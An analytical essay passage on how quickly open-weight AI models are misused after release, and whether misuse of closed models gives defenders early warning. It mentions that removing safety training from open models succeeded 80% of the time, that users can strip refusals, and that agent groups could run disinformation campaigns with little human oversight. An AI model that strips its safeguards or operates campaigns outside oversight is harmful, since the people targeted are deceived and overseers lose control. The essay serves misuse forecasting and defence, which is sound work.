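For propaganda, NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* warns that groups of agents can run entire disinformation campaigns with little human oversight, and reports that attempts to strip the safety training from open models succeeded 80% of the time. As in the 2019 GPT-2 experiment with extremist propaganda, researchers have shown that it can be done, but automating the writing and posting doesn't make people believe the content.

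Agents should therefore most shorten the time between a model's release and the first harm where software can do nearly every step, as in breaking into a poorly protected network. They should make less difference where someone has to persuade a stranger or fool a bank, though agents that can hold a convincing phone call would shorten the delay there too. They barely change the timing of sexual images, which already appear within days. If this is right, the gap between the first harms and the later ones will shrink with each generation of open agents. If confirmed frauds and intrusions still take as long to appear after several such releases, either the number of steps was not the obstacle or nobody is recording the cases.

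### Do closed models give early warning?

Open models usually reach a given ability later than closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In principle, how people use closed models today predicts how they will use open ones about half a year later.

How much of that time defenders can use depends on how fast anyone notices:

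warning time = lag − time until the first misuse − time to detect and publish it

Suppose open models lag comparable closed models by six and a half months. If criminals take two months to find a use for a new closed model, and the company takes three more to catch them and publish a report, defenders have six weeks to prepare before the open model is released. If the company takes five months instead of three, the report comes out after the open model.

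These warnings have a mixed record. OpenAI described racist role-play in March 2022, three months before news of GPT-4chan, and users were having sexual conversations with closed chatbots years before they could have them with LLaMA. Both were good predictors of what came next. At the start of 2026, people asked Grok for sexualized edits of women's photographs, and that June Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded a large number of similar requests to open models.

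The early violation rate for DALL-E 2 would have led a forecaster to expect very little abuse of Stable Diffusion, which came out less than five months after DALL-E 2. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system flagged 0.05% of the first three million images as possible violations, and reviewers confirmed 30% of those. That makes 450 images, or about one in 6,700. The rate was low because OpenAI's safeguards worked and only a limited group had access. It also covered only images that the model had made, so it left out requests that the filters refused.

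Records of the requests that closed models refuse would be very useful for predicting how people will misuse open models, because users can soon remove an open model's refusals. Closed-model companies have these records, but they mostly publish descriptions of particular cases. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation and a set of anti-American articles in Spanish. Such cases help investigators recognize a method, but they don't show how common it is. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Monthly counts of refused requests, sorted by type, would give developers of open models several months' notice of what people will try.

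Even complete counts of misuse on closed models would be a weaker guide to the most serious attacks. Someone planning such an attack has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and may wait for an open model that is good enough. For biological weapons especially, a period of little recorded misuse on closed models would be a poor reason to release an open one.
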